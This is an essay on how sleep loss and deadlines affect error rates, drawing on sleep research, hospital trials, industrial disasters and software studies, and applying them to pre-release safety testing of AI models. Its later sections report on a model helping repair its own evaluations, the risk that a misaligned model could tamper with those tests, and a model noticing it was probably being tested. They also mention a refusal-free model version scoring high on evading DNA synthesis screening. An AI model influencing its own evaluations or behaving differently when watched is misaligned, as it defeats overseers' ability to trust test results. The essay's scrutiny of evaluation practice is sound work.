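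A later review by Matre, Skogstad and colleagues, *Safety incidents associated with extended working hours* (2021), was more cautious. They examined 22 studies and concluded that working more than 12 hours a day raises the risk of an accident, injury or near miss by about 24 percent. Their estimate for weeks of more than 55 hours was the same, but so uncertain that the true effect could be a slight reduction in risk. They found almost no effect for weeks of 41 to 54 hours. They rated all this evidence as low certainty because none of the studies they counted was a randomised trial.

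The evidence in both papers is stronger for long days than for long weeks. The two-process model predicts this, because someone working late in a 14-hour day is under high sleep pressure, while someone working an extra Saturday morning need not be. This suggests that weekly hours are a poor guide to risk at an AI lab unless their distribution is also known. For example, a 36-hour push followed by three days off looks moderate as a weekly total.

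### The hospital trials

Hospitals are a strong test of the claim that long hours cause mistakes, because junior doctors are highly trained and motivated, their mistakes matter, and researchers have been able to randomise their schedules. The trial results seem to contradict each other.

In 2004, Landrigan and colleagues compared two schedules for first-year doctors in the intensive care units of a Boston hospital. The traditional schedule had shifts of 24 hours or more and a week of about 85 hours. The alternative removed the very long shifts and cut the week to about 65 hours. Doctors on the traditional schedule made 36 percent more serious errors (136 per 1,000 patient-days, compared with 100) and had more than twice as many lapses of attention at night. Some AI lab staff report similar hours, so the result looks directly relevant. However, the observers who counted the errors could hardly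 avoid knowing which schedule a doctor was on, and Matre and colleagues rated the study at high risk of bias.

Two much larger trials then found no harm from looser rules. The FIRST trial randomised 117 American surgical training programmes either to follow the standard limits on shift length and rest or to ignore many of them. Patients died or had serious complications in 9.1 percent of cases in the flexible programmes and 9.0 percent in the others. The iCOMPARE trial made a similar comparison in 63 internal medicine programmes and found that flexible hours did not lead to meaningfully more deaths within 30 days.

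The ROSTERS trial, which Landrigan and colleagues published in 2020, tested two schedules in each of six paediatric intensive care units in the United States, one with shifts of 24 hours or more and one with shifts of at most 16 hours. The doctors made more serious errors on the schedule with shorter shifts, 97 per 1,000 patient-days compared with 79 on the other.

Two differences between the trials explain most of this. FIRST and iCOMPARE changed the rules for individual shifts but kept the cap of 80 hours a week, averaged over four weeks, for both groups. In iCOMPARE, first-year doctors on flexible schedules slept about 6.9 hours a day and those on standard schedules about 7.0. If long hours do harm through lost sleep, a trial whose groups sleep nearly the same amount shouldn't find much difference. Deaths are also an insensitive measure of errors, because nurses, pharmacists and senior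 doctors catch many of a junior doctor's errors before they kill anybody. The Boston researchers counted the errors themselves, including those that colleagues caught.

The second difference is workload. The Boston hospital used four doctors instead of three to cover the shorter schedule. Most of the ROSTERS hospitals had no such extra staff, and under the shorter shifts each doctor looked after an average of 8.8 patients instead of 6.7. Once the researchers adjusted for the number of patients per doctor, the extra errors disappeared. Doctors also made fewer errors under the shorter shifts in one unit and more in three.

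Patient numbers weren't randomly assigned, so the adjustment can't prove that workload caused the errors. Shorter shifts also mean more handovers, and information can be lost at each one. Still, workload fits the Boston and ROSTERS results better than shift length alone does.

If managers cap the hours of the people checking a model without moving the deadline or adding staff, the conditions will resemble those in the ROSTERS trial. Staff would probably be better rested, but their checking might get worse.

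### Texas City

*Safe limits on work hours for the nursing profession* lists the Exxon Valdez oil spill, the Challenger explosion, Three Mile Island and Chernobyl among disasters that investigators or researchers have partly attributed to long hours at night. Most such attributions are hard to check. Fatigue's role is easier to check in the explosion at BP's Texas City refinery on March 23, 2005, which killed 15 people and injured 180, because the US Chemical Safety Board, a federal investigator, documented the operators' schedules in its 2007 report.

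Operators restarting a unit after maintenance pumped flammable liquid into a tall tower for more than three hours without letting any out. A faulty gauge showed the level falling while it was rising, and a high-level alarm did not sound. The tower overfilled, liquid escaped through a vent stack open to the air, and the vapour caught fire.

The operators had been working 12-hour shifts, or 84 hours a week, for at least 29 days in a row. The operator at the control board typically slept five to six hours a night, close to the six-hour group in the experiment by Van Dongen and colleagues, but for twice as long. The Board concluded that fatigue had probably impaired the operators' judgement, citing their efforts to bring down spikes in the tower's pressure without finding out why it was rising. Sleep loss is known to make people get stuck on one aspect of a problem, and *Need for Sleep* (Fucci,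 Scanniello and colleagues, 2018) lists persisting with ineffective solutions among the effects that medical researchers have found.

A rested operator would still have faced the false reading and the alarm that failed to sound. The Board also blamed cuts in staffing and training, poor maintenance, and a control room in which one person had to watch three units during a start-up. BP had no fatigue policy at the site. The accident is good evidence that a company can let people work 84-hour weeks on a hazardous task without anyone stopping it, and reasonable evidence that fatigue removed a last chance to notice the mistake. It can't show that the tower would have been safe if everyone had been well rested.

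### Hungry judges and willpower

Two popular findings about tired decision-makers should be left out of the argument. The first is from 2011, when Danziger and colleagues reported that judges on Israeli parole boards granted about 65 percent of requests at the start of a session and almost none by the end, and that the rate rose again after a meal break. Many writers have cited this as proof that making decisions exhausts people.

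Weinshall-Margel and Shapard pointed out in 2011 that the parole cases were not heard in random order. Prisoners without a lawyer, who usually lose, tended to appear at the end of a session. Glöckner showed in 2016 that judges could produce a similar pattern by not starting long cases just before a break, since favourable rulings take longer. A drop in favourable rulings from 65 percent to nearly zero within a couple of hours is also implausibly large, given that whole nights without sleep have much smaller effects on most tests of reasoning.

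The second finding is ego depletion, the idea that self-control draws on a limited supply that runs down with use. Early studies seemed to support it strongly. In 2016, a group of 23 laboratories ran the same experiment on more than 2,000 people and found an effect close to zero. In 2021, Kathleen Vohs, a long-standing supporter of the idea, led a second project with 36 laboratories, which found an effect almost as small.

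These two failures mean that a lab has little reason to worry about how many decisions someone makes in an ordinary morning. They don't show that people can make careful decisions for 14 hours without getting worse at it. The well-supported concerns are lost sleep, night work and very long days.

### From volunteers and doctors to engineers

The experiment closest to the work of an AI lab is by Fucci and colleagues, who studied 45 final-year computer science students in Italy. Twenty-three agreed to stay up all night and 22 slept as usual. At 9 a.m. they all had 90 minutes to write a small program that turns English words into Pig Latin, which the researchers tested with 13 hidden checks. Students who had slept passed 28.6 percent of the checks on average, compared with 14.4 percent for those who had stayed up.

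The rested students passed nearly four of the 13 checks and the sleepless ones not quite two. The task was evidently hard for everybody, which makes the 50 percent drop less dramatic than it sounds. The students also chose their own group, because the researchers couldn't ethically force anyone to stay awake. The sleepless students did less and kept less closely to the method they had learned, writing each test before the code, but neither difference was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. They also spent a larger share of their edits on fixing slips in their code.

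The same paper describes a study by Althoff and colleagues of more than 31,000 users of Microsoft products, which linked data from wearable sleep trackers to how fast people typed and clicked on a search engine. One night of less than six hours' sleep slowed people by up to 4 percent, and after two such nights they took up to six days to recover fully. This slowdown is much smaller than the laboratory figures, and it is probably a better guide to how one bad night affects desk work. The study measured speed but not what people overlooked.

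Engineers will probably do better than the volunteers in these experiments. They can take breaks, which people watching the Mackworth clock could not. They care about the result, and their work is more interesting than spotting signals on a screen. They can run an automated test instead of relying on their eyes, or leave a puzzling result until the next morning. Many people who work long weeks still sleep seven hours, at least outside the final days before a launch.

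There are also reasons to expect AI lab staff to do worse than the people in these studies. Most of the experiments lasted a few days and the longest two weeks, while some staff describe longer sprints. The volunteers usually had no deadline, so they could slow down when the task allowed it. Doctors have patients who visibly deteriorate after a serious mistake and colleagues who come to the bedside independently, but a model with an undetected dangerous ability shows no visible change.

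How much of the evidence applies to work at AI labs probably depends on the task. Reading several hundred transcripts for a few signs of deception, or sorting through alerts when only one in a hundred is real, requires vigilance, which is the ability that sleep loss damages first and that people are worst at judging in themselves. Debugging a test that has obviously crashed is closer to the reasoning problems that sleepless volunteers solved almost as well as rested ones. Deciding whether an odd result deserves another day of investigation falls somewhere in between, and no good experiment has tested it. No published experiment has compared how tired and rested engineers read the same set of AI test results, although a lab could run one with a few dozen staff in an afternoon and the following night.

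## What people skip when the deadline is fixed

A well-rested engineer can still skip a check for lack of time. In a launch push, lost sleep and a fixed date usually come together, so it's easy to blame one for the effects of the other. Sleep loss mainly reduces what people notice, while a deadline changes what they decide to look at and can change what they tell their manager.

### Speed and accuracy

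People can make almost any decision faster if they accept more mistakes. Psychologists call this the speed-accuracy trade-off, and Kuutila and colleagues note in their review of time pressure in software work that researchers have observed it even in ants and bumblebees. So neither speed nor accuracy is much use as a measure on its own. A reviewer who starts reading twice as many transcripts a day may have improved or started skimming.

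Having less time doesn't always do much harm, though. Suppose a tester finds ten faults in the first hour, five in the second and two in the third. Stopping after two hours saves a third of the time and misses only two of the 17 faults. Whether that is worthwhile depends on which two they are, and the faults that take longest to find may well be the ones nobody had thought of.

Some pressure may even help. According to the Yerkes-Dodson law, from early twentieth-century psychology, performance improves as people become more alert, then declines once the pressure passes a certain point. Researchers also distinguish pressure that people experience as a challenge, such as an urgent and important goal, from pressure they experience as a hindrance, such as an impossible schedule. Kuutila and colleagues cite the Apollo 13 ground crew as a team that worked exceptionally well under extreme time pressure.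 Many AI researchers probably see their deadlines as a challenge too. But the ground crew were solving a problem that everyone could see, while people testing a model before a launch are looking for problems that may not be there.

### Why managers don't see the shortcut

In *The Effects of Time Pressure on Quality in Software Development* (2001), Robert Austin of Harvard Business School used game theory to explain why developers who care about quality sometimes deliberately lower it. In his model, they weigh quality against the harm a missed deadline could do to their careers. Economists call this an agency problem, because the manager can see whether the work arrived on time but not how the developers did it.

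*Turn Up the Schedule Pressure, Improve the Quality, Says O.R. Study* (2001), a release from INFORMS, the society that published Austin's paper, describes his example of a manufacturing company installing software in a new plant. The developers knew that failures would be expensive. When they ran late, they took a shortcut that they knew would eventually crash the system, but only after their own part in it had become less obvious. They met the deadline, but a few months later the software failed as they had expected, and the shutdown cost more than a late installation would have.

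A simplified version of the model, with invented numbers, shows how taking a hidden shortcut can be rational. Suppose a developer who asks for more time loses 10 points of standing if her colleague delivers on time, and nothing if he is also late, because then lateness looks normal. If she takes a hidden shortcut, she loses 4 points on average, since it may fail later and be traced to her. The deadlines are loose enough that an honest developer meets 70 percent of them. When she can't meet one, her expected loss from asking for more time is 0.7 × 10 = 7 points, so she takes the shortcut.

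Now suppose management tightens the deadlines until an honest developer meets only 30 percent of them. She then loses an expected 3 points by asking for more time, which is less than she would lose by taking the shortcut. Austin's counterintuitive result is that adding slack to deadlines doesn't always protect quality, because it makes the remaining cases of lateness more embarrassing. According to INFORMS, he advises managers to keep two sets of dates, adding time to their best estimates when they plan the project and subtracting time from them when they set targets for developers, so that missing a target carries little stigma.

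The advice works only if colleagues are honest too. A colleague who takes a shortcut whenever he is late will always appear to be on time, so someone who asks for more time will lose the full 10 points however tight the deadlines are. Derek Jones, on his blog *The Shape of Code*, describes the model as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which both players end up worse off when each does what is best for himself.

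The model was well known for years before anyone tested it. *Impact of time pressure on software quality* presents two laboratory experiments as its first empirical test, but volunteers have no careers to protect, so experiments can only partly settle whether the model is right. Still, the incentive the model describes is easy to recognise. One developer quoted in StickyMinds' *Will tighter deadlines improve software quality* wrote that "No one ever, ever got a bad review for shoving out sloppy, unmaintainable software."

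Austin's remedy suits internal milestones better than launches. Managers can treat a team's weekly target as a stretch goal that people often miss, but everybody is supposed to meet a launch date that the company has announced, or chosen to beat a competitor. A tester who needs three more days is then in the same position as the developer with the rarely missed deadline. Her shortcut would also be safer for her than the one at the plant, which was certain to cause a crash. Nobody will find out if she skips a test of a dangerous ability that the model turns out not to have.

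### Putting a number on time pressure

The Human Error Assessment and Reduction Technique (HEART) is a widely used method for estimating how much various conditions raise the chance of human error. Williams developed it at Britain's Central Electricity Generating Board and described it in *A data-based method for assessing and reducing human error* (1988). Analysts have since applied it in the nuclear, rail, healthcare and offshore industries.

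An analyst first classifies the task as one of nine general types, each with a base rate of error under good conditions. She then picks the relevant conditions from a list of 38, such as inexperience or a lack of independent checking. Each has a multiplier, which is the most that the condition could raise the error rate. Finally, she judges how fully each condition applies, as a share between 0 and 1, and calculates:

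error probability = base rate × the product of [(multiplier − 1) × share + 1]

In Williams's original list, the multiplier is about 11 for too little time to detect and correct errors, but only 1.1 for disrupted sleep (Bell and Williams, 2016, *Consolidation of the HEART Human Reliability Assessment Principles*).

Suppose an engineer has to restore the settings of a safety filter by following a written procedure, with some checking. HEART's base error rate for this type of task is 0.003. If the analyst rates the shortage of time at 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1, the factor is (11 − 1) × 0.4 + 1 = 5, and the error probability rises to 0.015. If the engineer's sleep is also fully disrupted, the second factor is 1.1, and the probability rises only to 0.0165. In 1,000 attempts, the shortage of time adds 12 errors and the disrupted sleep adds 1.5.

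Sleep still matters to a lab worried about mistakes, even though these figures suggest that moving deadlines would help more. Bell and Williams raised the sleep multiplier to 1.2 for every 24 hours of sleep lost. They also added a time-of-day condition, which makes errors 2.4 times as likely at the worst hour, around 3 a.m., as at the best, around 4 p.m. If the same hurried engineer does the task at 3 a.m. after missing a night's sleep, her error probability is 0.015 × 1.2 × 2.4, or about 0.043, nearly three times the figure for being hurried alone.

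Even the higher sleep multiplier is probably too low for some tasks. Bell and Williams used studies that counted errors and excluded those that measured reaction times, which is how researchers often detect the effects of lost sleep. HEART also applies the same multiplier to every task, although lost sleep harms vigilance far more than logical reasoning. A multiplier that averages the two will be too high for reasoning and much too low for vigilance tasks such as reading long transcripts.

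The evidence behind the other multipliers is also thin. Bell and Williams went through some 25,000 papers and found only 180 that met their standards, which included at least ten participants in each condition. They kept 32 of the 38 original conditions unchanged, either because new studies supported them or because they found no evidence against them. Where data existed, they estimated the worst case partly by expert judgement. Some multipliers have almost no data, such as the one for having too many people on a task, which is now based on two old studies and one about driving tests. The paper cites no studies for the figure of 11 for time shortage. Williams was also reviewing his own method, and his consultancy paid for part of the work. He and Bell say that these conditions do have an effect, but that its size is still an open question.

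HEART can also produce impossible results. In *Estimating the impact of label design on reducing the risk*, Aceves-Gonzalez, Caro-Rojas and colleagues (2024) asked eight experienced nurses in Colombia to apply it to a neonatal intensive care nurse who has ten minutes to prepare two drugs. The nurses rated the time shortage at 0.9, which multiplies the base error rate by 10. They also included a lack of independent checks, interruptions, and drug labels that look alike. Together, these factors raised the error probability from 0.002 to 1.33. HEART's rules cap such results at 1, which would mean that the nurse always makes a mistake.

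Multiplying the factors treats them as independent, but the nurses said they often skip the independent check because of workload and short staffing, so the calculation partly counts the same problem twice. This would also happen at an AI lab, where a tight deadline both hurries the engineer and removes the colleague who would have checked her work. HEART is therefore more useful for ranking conditions than for predicting how many errors a team will make. In a validation study, 30 practitioners' estimates correlated with known error rates, so the rankings are better than guesswork.

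The largest multiplier in the nurses' calculation was for a lack of time to detect and correct errors, which is narrower than having to work fast. Someone who writes code quickly and has a day left to test it may be in a better position to catch errors than someone who writes it slowly and finishes an hour before the launch. The deliberate shortcuts in Austin's model are closer to another condition on HEART's list, a conflict between short-term and long-term objectives. Bell and Williams connect this conflict with the demand for a quick fix that puts off the main problem, but say that nobody has researched it systematically.

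### What happens in software teams

Kuutila and colleagues reviewed studies that measured the effects of time pressure in company projects or experiments. Quality fell in nine papers and rose in three, though in two of those three the effect was so weak that chance could easily explain it. Efficiency improved in seven papers, improved only up to a point in two, and fell in two. The reviewers concluded that time pressure makes people work faster and worse, and suspected that quality falls simply because people spend less time on the work.

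Researchers often cite Nan and Harter's 2009 study of 66 software projects for the idea that pressure helps until it becomes excessive. Lohan, Acton and Conboy (2014), for example, credit it with the "widely accepted inverted-U model". But Nan and Harter found this pattern only for budget pressure, where a project has less money or paid labour than the work needs. Under schedule pressure, where a project has less calendar time than estimated, project duration and labour use both kept falling as the pressure rose. An earlier paper by Nan and colleagues reported a U-shaped effect of schedule pressure, but it left out the sample size and the statistics.

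The difference matters for AI labs, which tend to have plenty of money and little time. Nan and Harter found no point at which a tighter schedule stopped saving labour, so managers who judge a push by the hours it took may see no reason to stop. The study is less clear about quality. Kuutila and colleagues interpret its appendix as showing worse quality under schedule pressure, but the evidence is a simple correlation that doesn't adjust for project size or complexity.

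Other company data are also mixed. In a study of 1,195 software features, each additional week spent on a feature was associated with a 0.8 percent lower likelihood that it would fail when engineers combined it with the rest of the product. The effect is real but small. Hale and colleagues found no significant difference in defects between projects with rushed and ordinary schedules at one company.

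Mäntylä and Itkonen ran an experiment closer to the work of a safety tester, in which 130 students tested software by hand, some of them with limited time. The hurried students found fewer defects each but considerably more per hour. The researchers calculated that a team of several hurried testers could find about as many defects as unhurried ones with 59 percent less effort, or 71 percent more defects with the same effort. The team would need extra time to sort out duplicates, because its members would often report the same defect.

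This result is the best argument in the software literature that short, intense testing can be good testing, but it depends on using the saved time to add testers. A lab that halves each tester's time and keeps the same number of people finds fewer defects in total. The students were also looking for ordinary defects, and the count treats them all as equal. A lab may care more about one rare and dangerous behaviour than about fifty minor faults.

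People apparently have no good way to speed up some tasks. When Topi and colleagues gave people less time to write database queries, they didn't write correct queries any faster, so they wrote fewer in total. At one telecoms company, staff blamed time pressure for 40 percent of all defects, but for 70 percent of those where the program used a wrong or inefficient method and only 17 percent of those where a function was missing or didn't do what the specification required. Staff made these judgements after the fact, so hindsight may have inflated the figures. Still, they suggest that time pressure does the most harm to work that requires thinking through a method, such as working out how to draw a hidden ability out of a model.

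Most of these studies ended when the project or experiment did. Computer models of software projects, based largely on interviews with developers and managers, give a less favourable picture of time pressure because they include what happens later. In one model, developers under pressure first work harder, then leave out requirements, reviews, tests and documentation, and eventually spend more time on maintenance than they saved. Most of the models assume that a compressed schedule increases the total work. A lab that looks at a single launch may therefore see the time saved but not the extra work that falls on the next one.

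Experience and burnout also change the effect of time pressure. In one study, professional accountants did better under time pressure while students did worse. In nursing, researchers have linked time pressure to worse patient safety, but only where burnout was also high. If the nursing result holds elsewhere, a deadline that does little harm in the first sprint of the year could do a good deal of harm in the fifth, if people are burned out by then.

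Two findings suggest ways to reduce the harm without moving the date. In an eye-tracking experiment on choosing software, people short of time looked more at general topics and less at details. They searched for information best when they were short of time and had to justify their choice in writing. At a large software company, managers scheduled buffer periods in which developers stopped coding and had no assigned tasks. The teams with buffers kept to their schedules better and met their release dates. But a buffer helps only if managers don't fill it with late work, as they would presumably be quick to do before an important launch.

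### Challenger and the burden of proof

A deadline can also affect the decision to go ahead. Perlow and colleagues followed an internet start-up for 19 months as it grew from four students into a $125 million company and then went bankrupt. Its fast decisions helped at first, but the board eventually ignored valid objections because speed had become more important than making good decisions.

Experiments give some reason to doubt that this is typical. In one, people under time pressure were more willing to report bad news and more likely to feel personally responsible for doing so. In another, they were less inclined to continue a failing software project. But participants in an experiment don't have a customer waiting or a manager who has already promised a date.

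The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on January 28, 1986, killing all seven people on board. The Rogers Commission, which investigated the accident for President Reagan, found that hot gas escaped through a joint in one of the booster rockets because the rubber seals, called O-rings, had failed in the cold. NASA had flown nine shuttle missions in 1985 and was aiming for 24 a year by 1990. The Commission concluded that this flight rate had stretched the system to its limits.

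On the evening before Challenger's launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, advised NASA not to launch below 53°F (12°C), the temperature of the coldest previous flight. The forecast was much colder. The engineers' evidence was incomplete, because gas had also got past the seals on a warm day, and they couldn't say exactly how cold was too cold. Lawrence Mulloy, NASA's booster project manager, replied, "My God, Thiokol, when do you want me to launch, next April?"

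Thiokol's managers asked for a break to confer privately. One of them told the vice-president for engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat, and the managers then recommended launching over their engineers' objections. Roger Boisjoly, one of those engineers, told the Commission that "it was up to us to prove beyond a shadow of a doubt" that launching was unsafe. In a normal flight review, he said, the burden was to prove that it was safe.

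When the evidence is uncertain, the burden of proof can decide the outcome. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that a launch would be unsafe. A team that may launch only if it is 95 percent sure the launch is safe has to wait, while a team that must launch unless it is 95 percent sure the launch is unsafe goes ahead, even if both have the same data and are equally honest. No one at NASA needed to change the rule formally, because when the date is fixed, people have to justify waiting rather than launching.

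Tiredness also played some part. An appendix to the Commission's report on human factors noted that some key managers had slept very little before the call, and criticised NASA's readiness to work excessive hours. But the engineers had raised the right concern in time, and the people who overruled them understood it. More sleep would not have changed the launch date, though it might have made Mulloy more patient.

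The sociologist Diane Vaughan offered a different explanation in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). She argued that over several years NASA's managers and engineers had come to accept seal damage as normal because each damaged flight had returned safely, and that the managers broke no rules that night. If she is right, schedule pressure on the final evening mattered less than the Commission thought, and a delay of a few days might only have postponed the accident to the next cold morning. The two accounts are partly compatible, since a busy flight schedule leaves little time to investigate damage that hasn't yet caused a disaster.

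The senior NASA officials who gave final approval for the Challenger launch had a signed recommendation to go ahead, but they did not know that Thiokol had first advised against launching or that an argument had followed.

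## Safety testing before a model launch when time is short

Executives who approve the release of an AI model depend on other people's reports, much as those NASA officials did. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 says that three teams tested the model for dangerous abilities and wrote up the results, and a fourth team criticised their report before it went to the executives. Even a critical reviewer can easily fail to notice that a test was skipped for lack of time.

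### Where the time goes

A lab can't just rerun last year's tests, because models become too capable for them. Opus 4.6 solved nearly every problem in Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, when it had 30 attempts at each. Anthropic concluded that its existing hacking tests could no longer track progress. Someone then has to build harder tests, which usually takes much longer than running them.

Tests also break. A hacking test typically consists of a few simulated computers and a program that scores the model's attempts. If one of the computers fails to start, or the program rejects an unusual but correct answer, the model gets a low score that doesn't reflect its ability. Engineers have to tell the broken tasks from the hard ones, fix the broken ones and run the test again.

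Elicitation, the work of drawing out what a model can do, can greatly change a test result. On one AI research task, Opus 4.6 scored more than twice as high with an experimental scaffold (the software that gives a model its tools and keeps it working through many steps) as with Anthropic's standard one. A team that ran out of time before trying the experimental scaffold would have reported a score less than half as high, with no reason to doubt it. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, a commentary on the system card, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points to a test of whether the model could time harmful actions strategically, where Anthropic staff had not drawn out enough of the model's ability to be confident in the result.

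For one programming test, Anthropic ran each of 89 tasks 15 times, in three batches at different times so that temporary conditions would not distort the average. More computers would speed up each batch, but running the batches closer together would weaken that protection.

People then have to interpret the output. Most transcripts are unremarkable, but a few contain something odd, such as the unexpected switches between languages that Anthropic examined in a case study in the Opus 4.6 system card. To explain an odd result, researchers have to think of possible causes, search the training data, and rerun the test with small changes. They can't schedule this work because they don't know how many odd results there will be.

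Outside testers need time to set up and access to the right version of the model. For its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests the biological abilities of AI models, ran four tests of knowledge and three of long tasks, and then its biologists questioned the model at length. One task involved getting around the safety screening at companies that make DNA to order. The version meant for launch refused to take part, but a version without learned refusals got the highest score SecureBio had recorded. A tester with access only to the launch version would not have learned what the model could do if someone got past its refusals.

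Writing up comes last of all, so it suffers even more than testing from earlier delays.

### GPT-4o, o3 and Grok 4

GPT-4o, launched in May 2024, was OpenAI's first big chance to apply its Preparedness Framework, a set of rules for testing models for catastrophic risks. The Washington Post, in a July 2024 article reprinted by the Sun Journal, reported that testers fitted the framework's evaluations into a single week to meet a date set by OpenAI's leaders. OpenAI had invited employees to a launch party before the testing began. Three people told the paper that some members of the safety team had felt pressured to hurry, and one of the three said, "We basically failed at the process."

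A member of the preparedness team, also speaking anonymously, agreed that the tests had taken a week and the timing had been "squeezed", but said a week was enough. His team had started dry runs a few weeks earlier and spent hundreds of thousands of dollars to have human evaluators ready in several cities. OpenAI's spokesperson said the company "didn't cut corners". The length of the tests is well established because both sides agree on it, but they dispute whether a week was enough.

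The preparedness team also had a fallback plan. If the tests turned up anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. This was sensible because a tester with bad news wouldn't have to ask for a delay. But the plan protected only against problems that testers could find within the week, and the team had warned the advisory group reviewing the results that the group would have little time to analyse them.

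Some of the testing took place outside that week. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card*, more than 100 external testers attacked various versions of the model from early March to late June 2024, though the last part of this period came after the launch. OpenAI published the system card on August 8, nearly three months after it released the model.

The representative recalled that after the launch his team had said, "Let's not do it again." In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had recently given staff and outside groups just days to evaluate its models. The report relied on eight people familiar with the matter, according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). Testers had six months for GPT-4, which was released in 2023. A current tester quoted in City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push* said, "This is when we should be more cautious,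 not less."

The comparison with GPT-4 probably exaggerates the decline. OpenAI was testing a model of that kind for the first time and had to work out how to do it. It could reuse much of that work for o3, the model it was about to release. But the other complaints in the report are harder to dismiss, and The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* describes two of them.

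Some safety tests involve fine-tuning, which means giving a model extra training on specialist material to see what a determined misuser could get out of it. OpenAI had promised to run such tests for dangers such as biological weapons, but reportedly ran them only on older, less capable models. The company replied that no standard requires fine-tuning, and that it follows best practice and documents its methods openly. The tests need special datasets and outside experts as well as time, so cost may have mattered as much as the lack of time.

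The other complaint was that staff tested checkpoints (intermediate versions of a model) while development continued. A former technical employee called this bad practice. OpenAI said the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models. Testing checkpoints is the obvious way to start early, and Anthropic does it too. For Opus 4.6, it based its assessment of the most serious risks on the highest score that any version achieved. This gives some protection if the final round of tests is hurried, because a low score in that round can't replace an earlier high one.

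Johannes Heidecke, who leads safety systems at OpenAI, said that the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. But METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do on their own, reported that month that it had tested o3 for OpenAI in a relatively short time and with simple scaffolds, and that more effort at elicitation would probably have produced higher scores.

xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 with no safety report at all. Boaz Barak, who works on safety at OpenAI, called the way xAI had handled safety "completely irresponsible", and Samuel Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, called the release reckless. Both work for competitors, but their own companies had been publishing such reports for years. Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI, replied that the company had tested Grok 4 for dangerous abilities. It published a short report in August, about six weeks after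 the release.

Grok 4 is an example of missing documentation, though it is often cited as an example of rushed testing. When it came out, nobody outside xAI could tell how long the company had tested it. xAI was not alone, since Google had published its report on Gemini 2.5 Pro about three weeks late that spring. xAI has since become more open. Its account of Grok 4.6, released in August 2026, describes testing biological abilities before release and names LatchBio as one of the outside groups that test its models before and after deployment.

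### When a model helps repair its own tests

The most direct statement by a lab about time pressure is in section 1.2.4.4 of the Opus 4.6 system card, "On evaluation integrity under time pressure". Anthropic states that its staff used Opus 4.6 extensively to debug the infrastructure for the model's own evaluations, analyse results and fix problems "under time pressure", and acknowledges that a misaligned model could use this access to influence the tests meant to measure it.

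Anthropic did not consider the risk significant for Opus 4.6 because it thought that models trained by its current methods were unlikely to have dangerous long-term goals, and because it had found no evidence of such goals in this one. The second reason is partly circular, since the model had helped repair some of the tests behind that finding. *When the Evaluator Becomes the Evaluated*, a critique posted on the forum LessWrong, makes this objection and argues that Anthropic acknowledged the problem without resolving it.

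A more ordinary danger is a simple mistake. Coding models sometimes suppress an error message without fixing its cause, and a test repaired this way would run smoothly but measure the wrong thing. An engineer with enough time would read the change before accepting it, but Anthropic warns that on compressed timelines "teams may accept code changes they don't fully understand". It doesn't say how many changes there were or how many a person read closely, so the passage shows that the practice existed but not that it spoiled any result. Anthropic deserves some credit for volunteering this, because outsiders could hardly have discovered it.

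The same pressure appears in the record of the next model, Opus 4.7. Anthropic had a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, review its alignment assessment of Opus 4.7. According to that review, staff had produced the assessment under real time pressure, some questions remained unexplained, and the evidence from internal use was thinner than for earlier models. The review isn't independent, because Anthropic made both models, but Anthropic chose to publish it.

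Anthropic concluded that Opus 4.8 did not exceed Mythos Preview in overall capability and that the risk of catastrophe remained low. A comparison like this can save a lot of time, because a lab that has thoroughly tested its strongest model can worry less about a weaker one. But any gap in the strongest model's tests carries over to later models compared with it.

OpenAI published the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on September 3 and expanded its alignment section six days later. The additions included a warning that the absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable in every setting. Corrections after publication are normal and better than none, but customers who read the card on launch day did not have this warning.

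### How long outside testers had in 2026

Outside testers seem to get the least time. SecureBio had access to two versions of GPT-5.5 for six working days, from April 2 to April 9, 2026. The model did extremely well on knowledge tests, while its results on longer tasks were strong but "less conclusive".

OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio five working days to assess GPT-6 Astra. SecureBio reduced the scope of its assessment and then received only four days, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). Several evaluation groups have adopted AEF-1, a standard that sets minimum conditions for their work. Under it, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 working days. Software researchers measure time pressure as the percentage cut from the time a job needs, so a 20-day job done in four days is under 80 percent pressure. The figure for SecureBio is lower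 because it had already reduced the scope of its work.

SecureBio's short testing window covered biology, while OpenAI put more work into hacking, the risk that worried it most. It had rated Astra Critical for hacking, the top level of its risk scale. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published two days before the release, describes a combination of automated tests and expert assessments. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra*, the company also required the model to pass an alignment evaluation before staff could use it internally.

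SecureBio's experience seems fairly common. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that outside evaluators often get 10 to 14 days of notice before a public release. Mowshowitz complained in February that even Anthropic was giving outside testers only days. Apollo Research, one of those testers, declined to give a formal assessment of Opus 4.6. The model had often remarked that it was probably being tested, and Apollo expected that the experiments needed to work around this would take significant time. This is the clearest public case of a short schedule leaving a question unanswered, and it is known only because Anthropic reported it.

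Some tests happen after the release. Before OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol, SecureBio tested it with OpenAI's filters off to measure the model's underlying ability. SecureBio checked the biological safeguards after OpenAI had given the model to a limited group of trusted organisations. The model refused 66 percent of high-risk requests, while the best models refuse more than 90 percent. A longer testing window might have allowed both tests before the release, although the final safeguards may not have been ready in time. Because the release was limited, the general public did not immediately get access to the model with these weaker safeguards.

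The public knows these dates mainly because SecureBio requires itself to disclose how long it had access and to say when that access was inadequate. Groups without such a rule may have had more or less time. Evaluators also have reasons to keep quiet. METR has acknowledged that its access to unreleased models and free computing gives it an incentive to stay on good terms with AI companies. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the nonprofit AI Futures Project, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power". He wants laws that require outside evaluations and specify how extensive they must be. The European Union's AI Act only recommends outside evaluations for large developers.

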